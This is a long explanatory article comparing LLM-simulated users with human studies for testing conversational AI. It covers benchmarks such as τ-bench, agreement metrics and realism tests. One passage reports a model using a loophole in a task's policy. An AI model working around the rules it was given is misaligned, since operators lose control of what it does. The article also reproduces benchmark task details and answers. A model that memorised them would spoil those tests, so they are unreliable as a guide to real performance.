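# Can simulated users replace human studies in testing AI systems before deployment?

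## What simulated users do, and what it would mean for them to replace people

A simulated user is a program that plays the person in a conversation with an AI system, so developers can test the system without recruiting people. Today the program is usually a large language model instructed to act as, for example, a customer, a student or someone looking for a film. It writes a message, the system replies, and they continue until one side ends the conversation. Developers use these conversations to check that an update has not broken an assistant, to test agents that operate software on a customer's behalf, and to produce training data, as Hathidara, Yu and colleagues describe in *MIRRORBENCH* (2026).

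Simulated users fall between the cheapest and the most expensive ways to test an AI system. The cheapest is a fixed question set, which consists of stored inputs, stored reference answers, and a score for how often the system's answers match the reference answers. For a conversational system, the stored input is part of an old conversation. The test covers only the next reply because a stored user cannot react to it, which is a serious limitation. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) compared a standard fixed-set score for eight film recommenders with the satisfaction that real users reported. The rankings of the recommenders on these two measures had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

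Simulated users react to what the system does, and a developer can run thousands of them overnight. The next stage is human studies, in which recruited or actual users work with the system. The developer then releases the system to a small share of customers. This release is often an A/B test, in which the developer shows two versions of the product to randomly chosen users and compares the results.

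Not every developer goes through all the stages. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends automated tests on every change before launch and A/B tests once there is enough traffic. It notes that conversational agents often need a second language model to play the user. The guide uses "human studies" to mean trained raters grading outputs, and recommends even those only for subjective questions and for calibrating automatic graders. A team that followed its overview of methods exactly might already have replaced people with simulated users before launch, with no outsider talking to a new version until a customer did.

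### Two types of simulator

The older type of simulated user keeps an agenda, which is a stack of things still to say with the most urgent on top. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) introduced it for a spoken tourist-information service. The simulated user has a goal made up of constraints (a bar, in the centre, serving beer) and requests (the bar's name, address and phone number). At the start, the stack holds one "inform" item for each constraint, one "request" item for each request, and a goodbye at the bottom.

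At every turn, the program takes one or more items off the top of the stack and turns them into a message. Based on the system's reply, update rules then add new items on top and delete those that no longer matter. In the paper's example, the system mistakenly offers a wine bar and asks about the price range. The program puts the answer "cheap" on the stack, with a correction about the beer above it. It sends the correction immediately and the answer about price a turn later.

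Probabilities determine both the number of items per turn and the choice of update, which is why Balog and Zhai, in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), object to the common label "rule-based". Schatzmann and colleagues set these probabilities by hand because they had no data to estimate them from. They trained a dialogue system on tens of thousands of simulated conversations, then had 40 people try it. The system recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations, or 90.6%. It took this trial with people to show that the simulator was good enough to train on. Zhang and Balog, in *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (2020), later applied the design to conversational recommenders, which suggest items such as films through dialogue.

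At each turn, a language-model simulator receives the instructions for its role, the conversation so far and usually a user profile (what this person knows, likes and sounds like), and it writes the next message. The model itself, rather than a stack, keeps track of what is left to ask, corrects misunderstandings and decides when to stop. Developers don't have to write rules for each new subject, and the messages are far more fluent, but developers have less control over them. Hathidara and colleagues list the usual faults as long-windedness, slipping out of the role, and following the goal only some of the time. It is also impossible to look up the reason for a particular message, as one can with an agenda.

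Some recent designs restore the stack. In *ARGUS* (2026), a language model first updates an explicit agenda and a pool of conditional instructions that the agent's behaviour can trigger. The prompt for this step forbids the model to write any dialogue. A separate step then puts the updated state into words.

### A customer-service task, from instructions to score

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench*, which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a simulated customer talks to a customer-service agent. In one retail task, the simulator's instructions give the customer's name, Mei Davis, her postcode and her requests. She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She should mention both requests together. If only one is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The instructions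 also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief.

The simulated customer has only these instructions and the conversation, with no access to the shop's database, tools or rules. The agent never sees the instructions, but it has a policy document and tools for looking up and changing customer and order records. The policy requires it to verify who the customer is and get explicit confirmation before it changes anything, and allows only one return or exchange request per delivered order. The agent therefore has to find the account, open the order, establish that it cannot grant both requests, calculate and state the two savings, get a decision and file the request. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the correct outcome is to return only the bottle. The simulated customer ends the conversation with a stop message.

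A short program then scores the task. It compares the database with the single correct final state and searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The task gets a 1 if both checks pass and a 0 otherwise. The success rate is the share of tasks that get a 1.

This check is quick and repeatable, but it can wrongly pass or fail an agent. As Yao and colleagues point out, a score of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for a good result, since an agent that filed the return without asking for confirmation would break the policy and still leave the same database. Anthropic reports that the check failed its model Opus 4.5 on a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor test, even though the model had found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

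*T1-Bench* (2026) still uses the same arrangement of simulated customer, tools and policies. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since released τ³-Bench, which corrects some of the older tasks and adds voice conversations and searches through company documents. Sierra reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of tasks in the airline, retail and telecom domains.

In τ-bench the simulated customer only talks, but in many other tests it also rates the system. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats producing the user's turns and rating the system as separate roles. A rating might cover how efficient the conversation was, or whether the user would come back. Developers can also assign the rating to an LLM judge, a language model that reads the finished conversation but took no part in it. The roles can fail independently.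 A simulator might write lifelike complaints and then give the system full marks, or write stilted messages that still expose the same failures that people would.

A τ-bench score depends on the simulated customer as well as the agent, even though a database check does the rating. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent, the 115 retail tasks and the scoring rule fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The newer model may communicate more clearly as a customer, or its training data may have included the tasks; the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

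### Four kinds of agreement

"Simulated users agree with real ones" can mean at least four things. Here, H(A) is system A's success rate with humans, and S(A) is its success rate with simulated users.

Simulated users may write messages similar to people's. *MIRRORBENCH* is designed to measure only this similarity, not whether the assistant succeeded. It compares the vocabulary of simulated users with that of the people in 795 real conversations, and uses LLM judges to assess how human the messages sound.

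The success rates H(A) and S(A) may be similar, differing by no more than some tolerance ε. Bernard and Balog (2024) state this condition in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, where ε depends on the purpose of the test.

Simulated users may rank systems in the same order as people do, so that S(A) is below S(B) whenever H(A) is below H(B). Zhang and Balog had proposed this as the requirement for a simulator, but Bernard and Balog object that it is too weak. Suppose two systems succeed with people at rates of 0.1 and 0.2. A simulator that puts the rates at 0.05 and 0.8 meets the requirement, and so does one that puts them at 0.15 and 0.25.

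Finally, a change may have the same effect on simulated users as on people, meaning that S(B) − S(A) is close to H(B) − H(A). When B is the new version of A, H(B) − H(A) is the treatment effect, which an A/B test estimates. In the example, the true effect is 0.1. One simulator estimates it exactly, even though its values for both A and B are wrong, and the other estimates 0.75.

If a simulator estimates every success rate to within ε, its estimate of the difference between two systems can still be off by as much as 2ε, so it is certain to rank them correctly only when the true gap is larger than that. For example, a simulator accurate to within five points could misrank two versions that are eight points apart. Correct differences guarantee the correct order but not correct success rates, because a constant error cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. Correct order does not guarantee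 that either the rates or the differences are correct.

A simulator can write messages similar to those of real users without matching them in other ways. In their 2024 paper, Bernard and Balog built five simple simulators and ranked them twice, by how closely their behaviour matched a reference group of users and by how closely they reproduced that group's success rate. The two rankings were negatively correlated in six of ten comparisons. In one case, the simulator that behaved more like the reference users missed their success rate by 80 points, while the one that behaved less like them missed it by 20. The experiment ranked only four simulators in each comparison and used a formula with hand-picked weights to determine which conversations counted as successes. It shows that a simulator can match users' behaviour more closely than another does and still reproduce their success rate less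 accurately, but it is too limited to show how often this happens.

### Measuring order and level

Rank correlation is the usual measure for order. It runs from −1, for a complete reversal, to 1, for the same order. Spearman's rho works from the difference dᵢ between the two ranks that system i receives. For n systems without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's tau works from pairs. Let C be the number of pairs that both methods put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders:

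τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Both ignore how far apart the systems' scores are. They also mean little when there are few systems. With three, a random ordering has a one-in-six chance of scoring a perfect 1.

For level, Seshadri and colleagues adapted a measure from research on classifiers, where it tests whether events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Their version sorts tasks into groups by difficulty. With hᵢ and sᵢ for the success rates with human and simulated users in group i, and wᵢ for the group's share of the human conversations:

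calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Grouping tasks by difficulty keeps opposite errors from cancelling out. Suppose tests with simulated users give success rates of 90% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, while tests with people give 80% and 30%. If the two groups are equally large, both averages are 55%, but the calibration error is 10 points.

Sorting tasks into difficulty groups can itself create part of the measured error. Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks by how many of five simulated runs succeeded. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 15%, it has a 44% chance of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the 0% group. If the same runs also supply sᵢ, even a simulated user identical to people would look too pessimistic in that group. Zhou and colleagues used five groups and based difficulty on the agent's average over all the simulators they tested. This makes the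 sorting less of a problem, but it also means that the two papers' figures are not directly comparable. Zero error is not a realistic target either, since separate batches of people in Zhou and colleagues' study differed from one another by about 8 points.

When all the scores are low, simulated users can seem to match human results more closely than they do. In their 2025 comparison of recommenders, Bernard and Balog scored each system by accepted recommendations per turn of conversation. A language-model simulator's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.015, compared with 0.107 for an agenda-based simulator. But the human scores averaged only about 0.018, so even the smaller error was nearly as large as the score being estimated. The language-model simulator's ranking of the systems had a Kendall correlation of only 0.366 with users' satisfaction, compared with 0.143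 for the agenda-based simulator.

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge on the same data:

| System | Success with people | Success with simulated users | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| B | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| C | 60% | 80% | 20 |

Simulated users rank the systems in the same order as people do, so rho and tau are both 1. Their scores are off by 25 points on average (with all tasks in a single group, the last column is each system's calibration error). Every difference between systems is also half as large as it is with people. For example, moving from A to B gains 10 points with people and 5 with simulated users.

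A developer who only wants to know which system is best can use these simulated results and would pick C. A developer who releases any system scoring above 65% would release all three, although none reaches 65% with people. A developer who will pay for an upgrade only if it gains at least 8 points would turn down the move from A to B, although it gains 10 points with people.

In this table the simulated rate is always 50 plus half the human rate, so anyone who knew that could convert one into the other. But they would need human results to discover the relationship, and the next system may not follow it. Suppose system D does very well with patient, well-organised customers and badly with everyone else, and scores 82% with simulated users and 45% with people. Adding it lowers rho from 1 to 0.4 and tau from 1 to 0.33, and a developer who picks the top simulated score now releases the system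 that does second-worst of the four with people.

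## Do simulated users talk like real ones? Comparisons of conversation records

To find out whether simulated users write like people, a developer needs only two sets of conversation records, one from real users and one from the simulator. A company that keeps logs already has the real ones. People or an LLM judge can then read a few conversations at a time and label the ones that seem human. A trained classifier can compare the full sets, and it often finds large differences where these judges find almost none.

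### The classifier two-sample test

The test turns a vague question about likeness into a sorting task:

1. Collect real conversations and have the simulator produce an equal number about the same problems.
2. Label each conversation "real" or "simulated", mix them, and put part of the mix aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the part put aside.

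A classifier that guesses is right half the time, so an accuracy of 0.5 means it could not tell the two sets of conversations apart. An accuracy of 1 means it sorted every conversation correctly.

The accuracy also limits how much the two sets can overlap. Let p(c) be the probability that conversation c comes up with real users, and q(c) the probability that it comes up with simulated ones. The total variation distance is

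TV = ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

Total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. On an even mix of samples from the two, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of ½ + TV/2. A trained classifier can't do better than that, so an accuracy of a means that TV is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. For example, an accuracy of 0.9 means that TV is at least 0.8. An accuracy near 0.5 is weaker evidence that the distributions are similar, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

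### Orange's simulated customers

Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, ran this test on technical support at Orange, the French telecommunications company. They used 97,419 text conversations between customers and human support staff, averaging 20 turns each. They fine-tuned six small open models, of up to about a billion parameters, on most of these conversations. Each model then played both the customer and the assistant in new conversations, working from short descriptions of the two roles. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did the same without fine-tuning.

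Sixteen volunteers from the company read pairs of conversations without knowing which were real, and picked the more realistic conversation and the more coherent customer in each pair. The researchers converted the 333 votes into Elo ratings, where a higher number means more wins against stronger opponents. An LLM judge also scored the coherence of each customer from 0 to 5.

| Source of the conversation | Classifier accuracy, whole conversation | Classifier accuracy, one customer turn | Volunteers' rating for realism | LLM judge's score for coherence |
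|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | – | – | 1111 | 4.52 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 0.977 | 0.779 | 1103 | 4.82 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 0.998 | 0.800 | 992 | 4.77 |
| Gemma 270M, fine-tuned | 0.986 | 0.636 | 947 | 4.43 |
| gpt-4o-mini, prompted | 1.000 | 0.929 | 845 | 4.98 |

The volunteers could barely tell the fine-tuned Qwen model, which has half a billion parameters, from real customers. The two were 8 Elo points apart, which means the real conversation would win about 51% of the time. This estimate is based on few votes, since the five sources make ten pairings and each pairing got about 33 votes on average. The classifier, however, correctly sorted 97.7% of the Qwen conversations and their real counterparts, so the total variation distance between the two is at least 0.95. It separated gpt-4o-mini conversations from real ones without error.

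Some of that accuracy comes from the assistant's messages, which the models also wrote. When Veyret and colleagues kept Qwen as the customer and made gpt-4o-mini the assistant, the classifier's accuracy rose from 97.7% to 100%. The single-turn test avoids this problem by having the model write one customer message in the middle of a real conversation. This gives the classifier much less simulated text to judge, but it was still right 77.9% of the time for Qwen.

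Spelling and tone don't explain the result either. The researchers had a language model translate all the conversations into polite English, which should remove most typos, slang and rudeness. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases still sorted the Qwen conversations with 96.1% accuracy, down from 97.5%. However, the researchers say classifiers might rely on features that don't matter.

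### Why single conversations pass and the collection fails

Simulated conversations can each be plausible and still form a collection that no group of real customers would produce. Suppose that 40% of real customers mention that they have already restarted the device, and 60% of simulated customers do. The remark would not look suspicious in any single conversation, but a classifier using only this habit would be right 60% of the time. If it used a hundred independent habits with the same 60–40 split and went with the majority, it would be right about 98% of the time. Small differences in frequency also add up in practice, but accuracy climbs more slowly because actual habits overlap.

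Orange's volunteers read three sample conversations before they started, too few to learn how often customers do anything, while the classifier learned from a large labelled set. Frequencies matter to a developer because a success rate is an average over all the conversations. If nearly all simulated customers say at the start that they have restarted the device, the test rarely checks whether the assistant asks about it.

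An LLM judge that reads one conversation at a time has the same limitation as the volunteers, and has its own biases. In the Orange study, the judge gave four of the six small models higher coherence scores than real customers, and gave gpt-4o-mini the highest score of all. The judge was also gpt-4o-mini, so it may have favoured its own style. The volunteers ranked gpt-4o-mini third for coherence and last for realism. As a simulated customer, it tended to write long, polished messages and skipped the steps that real customers take to solve a problem.

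*MIRRORBENCH*, the benchmark of 795 real conversations, shows more clearly how much depends on the choice of judge. Hathidara and colleagues used GPT-4o as the simulated user and changed only the judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the simulated and the real user ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81, and GPT-4o itself gave the highest score. In blind pairs, GPT-4o and GPT-5 picked the simulated user as more human more often than the real one, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. The researchers chose Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge for their main comparison of six simulators. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.70 with those of human annotators, so it is useful for averages but unreliable for any one conversation.

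Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro received this judge's highest realism scores on all four datasets in the benchmark. But on one dataset of short clarifying exchanges, every simulator, including these two, used a less varied vocabulary than people did. On another, Claude's vocabulary was more varied than people's.

Hathidara and colleagues also varied how much information they gave the simulator about the person it was playing. When they replaced a full description of the user's goal and manner with a topic of three to eight words, Claude's score for passing as human on one dataset rose from 0.620 to 0.838, but its similarity to the actual user fell slightly, from 0.213 to 0.189. A simulator can therefore sound more human while following the real user's goal less closely, and developers who test on specific tasks need it to follow that goal.

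### What simulated users leave out and what they add

A classifier's accuracy shows that real and simulated users differ, but not how. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) examined how 24 simulators differ from real users. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. A language model summarised each user's goals, and every simulator then pursued those goals in conversations with an assistant.

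Next, a language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, real or simulated, under six headings, such as how they phrase requests, what background they give and how they react to answers. The researchers converted the descriptions into vectors and grouped the vectors into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. To check the clusters, they showed people three descriptions, two from the same cluster, and people picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

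With P(c) and Q(c) for the shares of real and simulated conversations in cluster c, the gap in one direction is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log(P(c)/Q(c))

This is large when the simulator rarely does things that real users often do. KL(Q‖P) is large when the simulator often does things that real users rarely do. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines both by comparing P and Q with their average, M:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

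The score is 0 when the two sets of conversations are identical. Two matched sets of real conversations scored 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best simulator for coding, scored 0.246 for coding, about nine times as high as the real conversations, and 0.466 for writing. The only simulator that did much better on writing scored 0.411, but it was trained on WildChat, so it may have seen the test conversations.

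Part of this gap may come from the difference in assistants. The real users were talking to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model, and real people might also have behaved differently with Qwen. The baseline doesn't have this difference, because both of its sets of real conversations were with ChatGPT.

The details suggest that much of the gap comes from the simulated users. When Gemini 3.1 Pro played a user with a coding problem, it asked for alternatives, rejected proposals and pointed out errors about as often as people do. But it rarely wrote the short, businesslike commands common among real users, and it added greetings, thanks and praise that real users seldom include.

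Using several models as simulators helps only if they behave differently, but many behave alike. Drawing each conversation at random from Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence for coding from 0.246 to 0.226. Mixing gemma-4-31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly, did worse than using gemma alone.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found the same excess of friendliness in 1,000 conversations on 16 subjects, from cybersecurity to song writing. Simulated users gave far more positive feedback than people did and talked more about their relationships, past and plans. They also wrote more. Real users averaged 150 words per conversation, compared with 418 for GPT-4o-mini and 659 for GPT-5.2. With an invented persona suited to the task, GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 words, and what it revealed about itself was even less like what real users reveal.

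Real and simulated users also asked the chatbot for different things. People applying for jobs mostly told it to write or revise something, such as a CV, while GPT-4o-mini, simulating a job applicant, asked how to improve one. A test built on the simulated conversations would measure how well a chatbot gives advice, when its real users mainly need it to write. Liu, Yun and colleagues expect tests with these easy simulated users to overstate how good chatbots are. This is reasonable, but conversation records can't confirm it without success rates from people.

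### Reactions to a bad system

All these comparisons use conversations with existing systems. But developers mostly want simulated users for testing a version that nobody has used yet, which may behave quite differently from the one in the logs. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) designed a dataset to check whether simulated users still talk like real ones when the system behaves differently.

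At Google's request, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with a conversational recommender, in 4,146 conversations. The researchers secretly sent about one conversation in five to a deliberately bad recommender, which misread keywords, digressed into trivia and searched with only part of the product information. After each conversation, participants reviewed it and recorded how they had felt at every turn. Their average frustration was 0.16 with the bad recommender and 0.06 with the good one. Their average satisfaction was 0.23 with the bad recommender and 0.38 with the good one.

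The researchers then built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, the second also received the three most similar human conversations as examples at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on the human conversations. None came close to passing as human. A trained classifier told simulated conversations from human ones with 99% accuracy, and one that used only words and word pairs reached 92%. The trained classifier gave simulated conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being human.

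Other results from the same study show that a simulator can pass because the classifier is weak. A language model given instructions for the sorting task but no training was right 57% of the time, which could have been taken as evidence that the simulators were realistic. A classifier trained to recognise the instructions-only simulator mistook about 96% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations for human ones.

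Meshi and colleagues also ran a more demanding check, which they call counterfactual validation. They gave the two data-driven simulators only conversations with the good recommender, then had them talk to the bad one. Both changed in the same direction as people had, showing more frustration, asking for clarification more often and accepting fewer recommendations. The simulator with only instructions stayed polite and patient, although it had been told to quit if it got too annoyed.

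This is a stronger check than likeness because it tests whether the simulator captures the difference between two systems, which is what a developer wants to measure. Suppose a simulator reproduces conversations with the good recommender perfectly, but its simulated users are just as satisfied with any other recommender. It would pass every likeness test on the existing logs, yet a developer who used it to compare the two recommenders would conclude that they are equally good. In the notation used earlier, S(A) would be correct, but S(B) − S(A) would be 0 whatever the true difference was. The check also uses a system that is missing from the simulator's data, as a new version always is.

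This is still only one check with one kind of bad recommender. A simulator that reacts plausibly to irrelevant trivia might not react plausibly to an assistant that repeats itself or talks too much. The check also relies on an LLM judge to estimate simulated users' frustration. For real participants, the judge's estimates had a Kendall correlation of only 0.168 with what the participants said they had felt, and human onlookers did no better, at 0.12. The judge also exaggerated the difference between the two recommenders.

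The human data in this comparison also have weaknesses. People accepted 10.8% fewer recommendations from the bad recommender, but the difference was not statistically significant. Meshi and Goldman (2026) add in Google's blog post about *ConvApparel* that all participants knew they were using an experimental prototype that might work badly. That may have made them more forgiving than ordinary shoppers.

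### Why a good assistant makes an odd user

Developers train assistants to write complete, well-organised and unambiguous messages, to stay polite, and to keep helping for as long as the conversation lasts. People who use assistants do little of this. Typing takes effort, so they leave things out, add details when the first answer disappoints them, and stop without saying goodbye. A model that plays a user has to suppress much of its training, and instructions such as "be brief" only partly help.

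Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained a model to play the user. They trained it on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to predict the human's messages rather than the assistant's. A conversation with five user messages gives six training examples, one for each message and one for the decision to stop. The model also receives a short summary of what the user wants. The researchers kept this summary vague because a simulator with a detailed goal repeats it, while one without a goal cannot be steered towards a task.

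The researchers who trained UserLM-8b measured how well it fit real user messages with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. On conversations from a separate dataset, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 20.8 for the best model outside the UserLM family. Training worked better when it started from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, than from one already trained as an assistant.

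Naous and colleagues also concluded that better assistants make worse simulators, but results from newer models don't support this. Of the models that Mehri and colleagues prompted to play users, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the closest to real users, well ahead of smaller models from the same families. But in a preliminary experiment on writing, Mehri and colleagues found that a small Qwen base model was closer to real users than the assistant made from it.

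Tests by other researchers suggest that training on logs helps, but more in some respects than others. In the comparison by Liu, Yun and colleagues, UserLM-8b came closest to real users in most respects. Its mix of positive, negative and absent feedback differed from the real one by about 7 points, compared with 25 to 45 for the prompted models, on a scale where 0 means identical. However, it wrote only 90 words per conversation, compared with 150 for people, partly because a filter recommended by its developers rejects messages of more than 25 words. Its vocabulary was also much less varied than people's, and it was poor at deciding when to stop. People express sadness more often when writing songs than when looking for brand names, but UserLM-8b did not reproduce this difference. Some of the test conversations came from WildChat, which probably improved its results.

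In coding and maths conversations, a GPT-4o assistant solved 74.6% of tasks when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. It may well be, but a simulator that loses track of its task or leaves out something essential would also lower the success rate. Only a test of the same tasks with people could show which figure is closer to the success rate with real users.

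### Training for reactions rather than wording

A model trained to imitate conversation logs word for word may pick up a user's emojis and miss the objection, because the same person might express the same objection as "bad idea" one day and as a sarcastic compliment the next. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *HumanLM* by having the model first state what the user believes, wants, feels, values and thinks of the matter at hand, and how they tend to communicate. The model then writes a reply based on these statements. An LLM judge compares the statements with the person's real reply, and the model gets a reward for those that fit.

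On six datasets of real people's writing, from news comments to emails, HumanLM scored an average of 13.2 out of 100 for matching what the person had actually said. Scores near 100 are not realistic, since people wouldn't reproduce their own replies either. HumanLM's average improvement over the best alternative on each dataset was 16.3%, but for conversations with AI assistants, the dataset that matters most for testing them, the score rose only from 5.83 to 6.08. In a live study with 111 participants, 55.9% rated HumanLM's reply as mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative. However, the participants were replying to a Reddit post, not using a system over several turns.

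Wu and Khatua report in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* that their team spent about a month trying to train on artificial data before turning to real data. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) had almost the opposite experience in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*. To test chatbots that offer emotional support, they wanted simulated users who would reveal private matters only if the chatbot earned it, so that it couldn't score well just by asking many questions.

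Each of their simulated users has a list of things to reveal, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. A trust level from 0 to 4 determines which of these the user may mention. At levels 0 and 1, the user may mention only surface facts. If the chatbot accurately reflects what the user feels, trust rises to 2 and the user may also mention feelings. If the chatbot keeps this up, trust rises to 3. The user may reveal deep vulnerabilities only at level 4, which trust can reach only from level 3. If the chatbot judges or lectures the user, trust drops by one level and the user becomes guarded about whatever they were about to say. The researchers used these rules to generate conversations, then fine-tuned models on the conversations so that the models would learn to withhold things without a program keeping track.

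In one test, each simulated person talked to a good chatbot and to a bad one that touched on sore points. A person scored +1 for getting beyond surface facts only with the good chatbot, −1 for doing so only with the bad one, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.61 for a model trained on generated conversations, 0.52 for one trained on a mix of generated and real conversations, and 0.08 for one trained only on real conversations.

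The real logs contained little data for learning this. The chatbot had done well in only 2.28% of the rated conversations, and only 2.18% of users had both a good and a poor conversation on record. Logs record what people did with the system they had, and seldom what the same person did with a better or worse one. *ConvApparel* had to create that comparison deliberately.

Liu, He and colleagues found only partial evidence that real people follow these rules. People tended to share deeper things after the chatbot had earned more trust, but the trust level did not reliably predict how much they revealed. Five raters, all members of the project team, saw a real person's next message beside the simulator's. They mistook the simulator's for the real one in 37.8% of 360 judgements, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the two apart.

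### What likeness is worth in a test

A program that replays old conversations at random, including the assistant's side, would pass the classifier test. The conversations are real, so no classifier could score above 0.5. But the program would be useless for testing a new assistant, because it can't respond to what the assistant writes. A simulator that ends every message with the same odd phrase would fail the classifier test completely. If assistants ignore the phrase, the simulator could still give the right success rate for each of them.

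Likeness therefore matters only in the respects that affect how the system under test performs, and conversation records alone don't show which those are. Liu, He and colleagues found a problem similar to Bernard and Balog's mismatch between likeness and success rates. Two of their simulators were equally good at withholding information, within the tolerance the researchers had set. Yet when the researchers used each simulator to test the same 12 chatbots, one chatbot's rank differed by three places. Repeating a test with a new random seed changed a chatbot's rank by one place at most.

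Comparisons of records are more useful for finding what a test misses. If simulated users are never curt, the developer can't learn how an assistant handles curt customers, however many conversations they run. If simulated users volunteer every detail, the test can't show whether the assistant asks for missing information. A developer can look for such gaps in existing logs with little effort, then add the missing behaviour to the simulation or test it with people.

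Nobody yet knows how realistic a simulator has to be. Meshi and Goldman call this an open question even for training assistants, and suggest training recommenders on simulators and measuring how well they do in the real world. Until this is known, a good result with simulated users shows only that the agent can handle that simulator, as Zhou and colleagues put it.

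## What happens when real people take the simulated customer's place

Researchers can find out whether a simulated user's odd habits change a test's result by giving the simulator's job to people. They can't tell this from conversation records. The agent, the tasks and the scoring rule stay the same, so any change in the success rate beyond what chance would explain comes from the change in users. Two teams published such experiments in 2026, both using τ-bench, the customer-service test in which a program checks the company's database after each conversation.

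Zhou and colleagues covered all 165 tasks. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Three different people attempted each task, which gave 495 conversations. Participants read the customer's instructions, chatted with the agent (OpenAI's GPT-5.2), ended the conversation with a stop command and filled in a survey. The same agent then served 31 simulated customers: 18 commercial models, nine open ones, and four that their developers had trained to act like users or to sound human.

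The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest figure would expect the agent to fail 22 customers in 100, when it would actually fail 36.

The four specially trained models, including UserLM-8b and a version of HumanLM, all produced success rates below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism. UserLM-8b, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic.

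### Blunt customers and obliging ones

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. A human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", tried a username when the agent couldn't find the account, and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and thanked the agent at the end. It needed three turns, compared with eight for the participant.

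In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The participant answered "No" and twice wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and asked the agent to help find the right booking, but also approved adding three bags to the wrong one.

Zhou and colleagues chose these conversations to illustrate a pattern, so the counts over all conversations are better evidence:

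| Share of the customer's turns that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain "please", "thanks", "sorry" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also gave more information at once. UserLM-8b averaged 4.8 details per turn, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people. On a set of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two turns, while people used 32%. People used accusatory language more than any of the simulators did.

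Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent in an "easy mode", since the agent rarely has to extract a missing detail or calm anyone down. This is a plausible explanation for the higher success rates, but the experiment changed every habit at once, so it can't show which habits matter. The counts are also crude, because they come from word lists and text patterns. The "error reaction" counts cover all the customer's turns, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

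### Six measures in one index

To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. Four of them describe behaviour: communication style, information pattern, clarification and error reaction. Each is an average over several counts like those in the table. If M is the simulator's value on a count and H is people's value, the match is

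Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. For its short turns, it is about 7.

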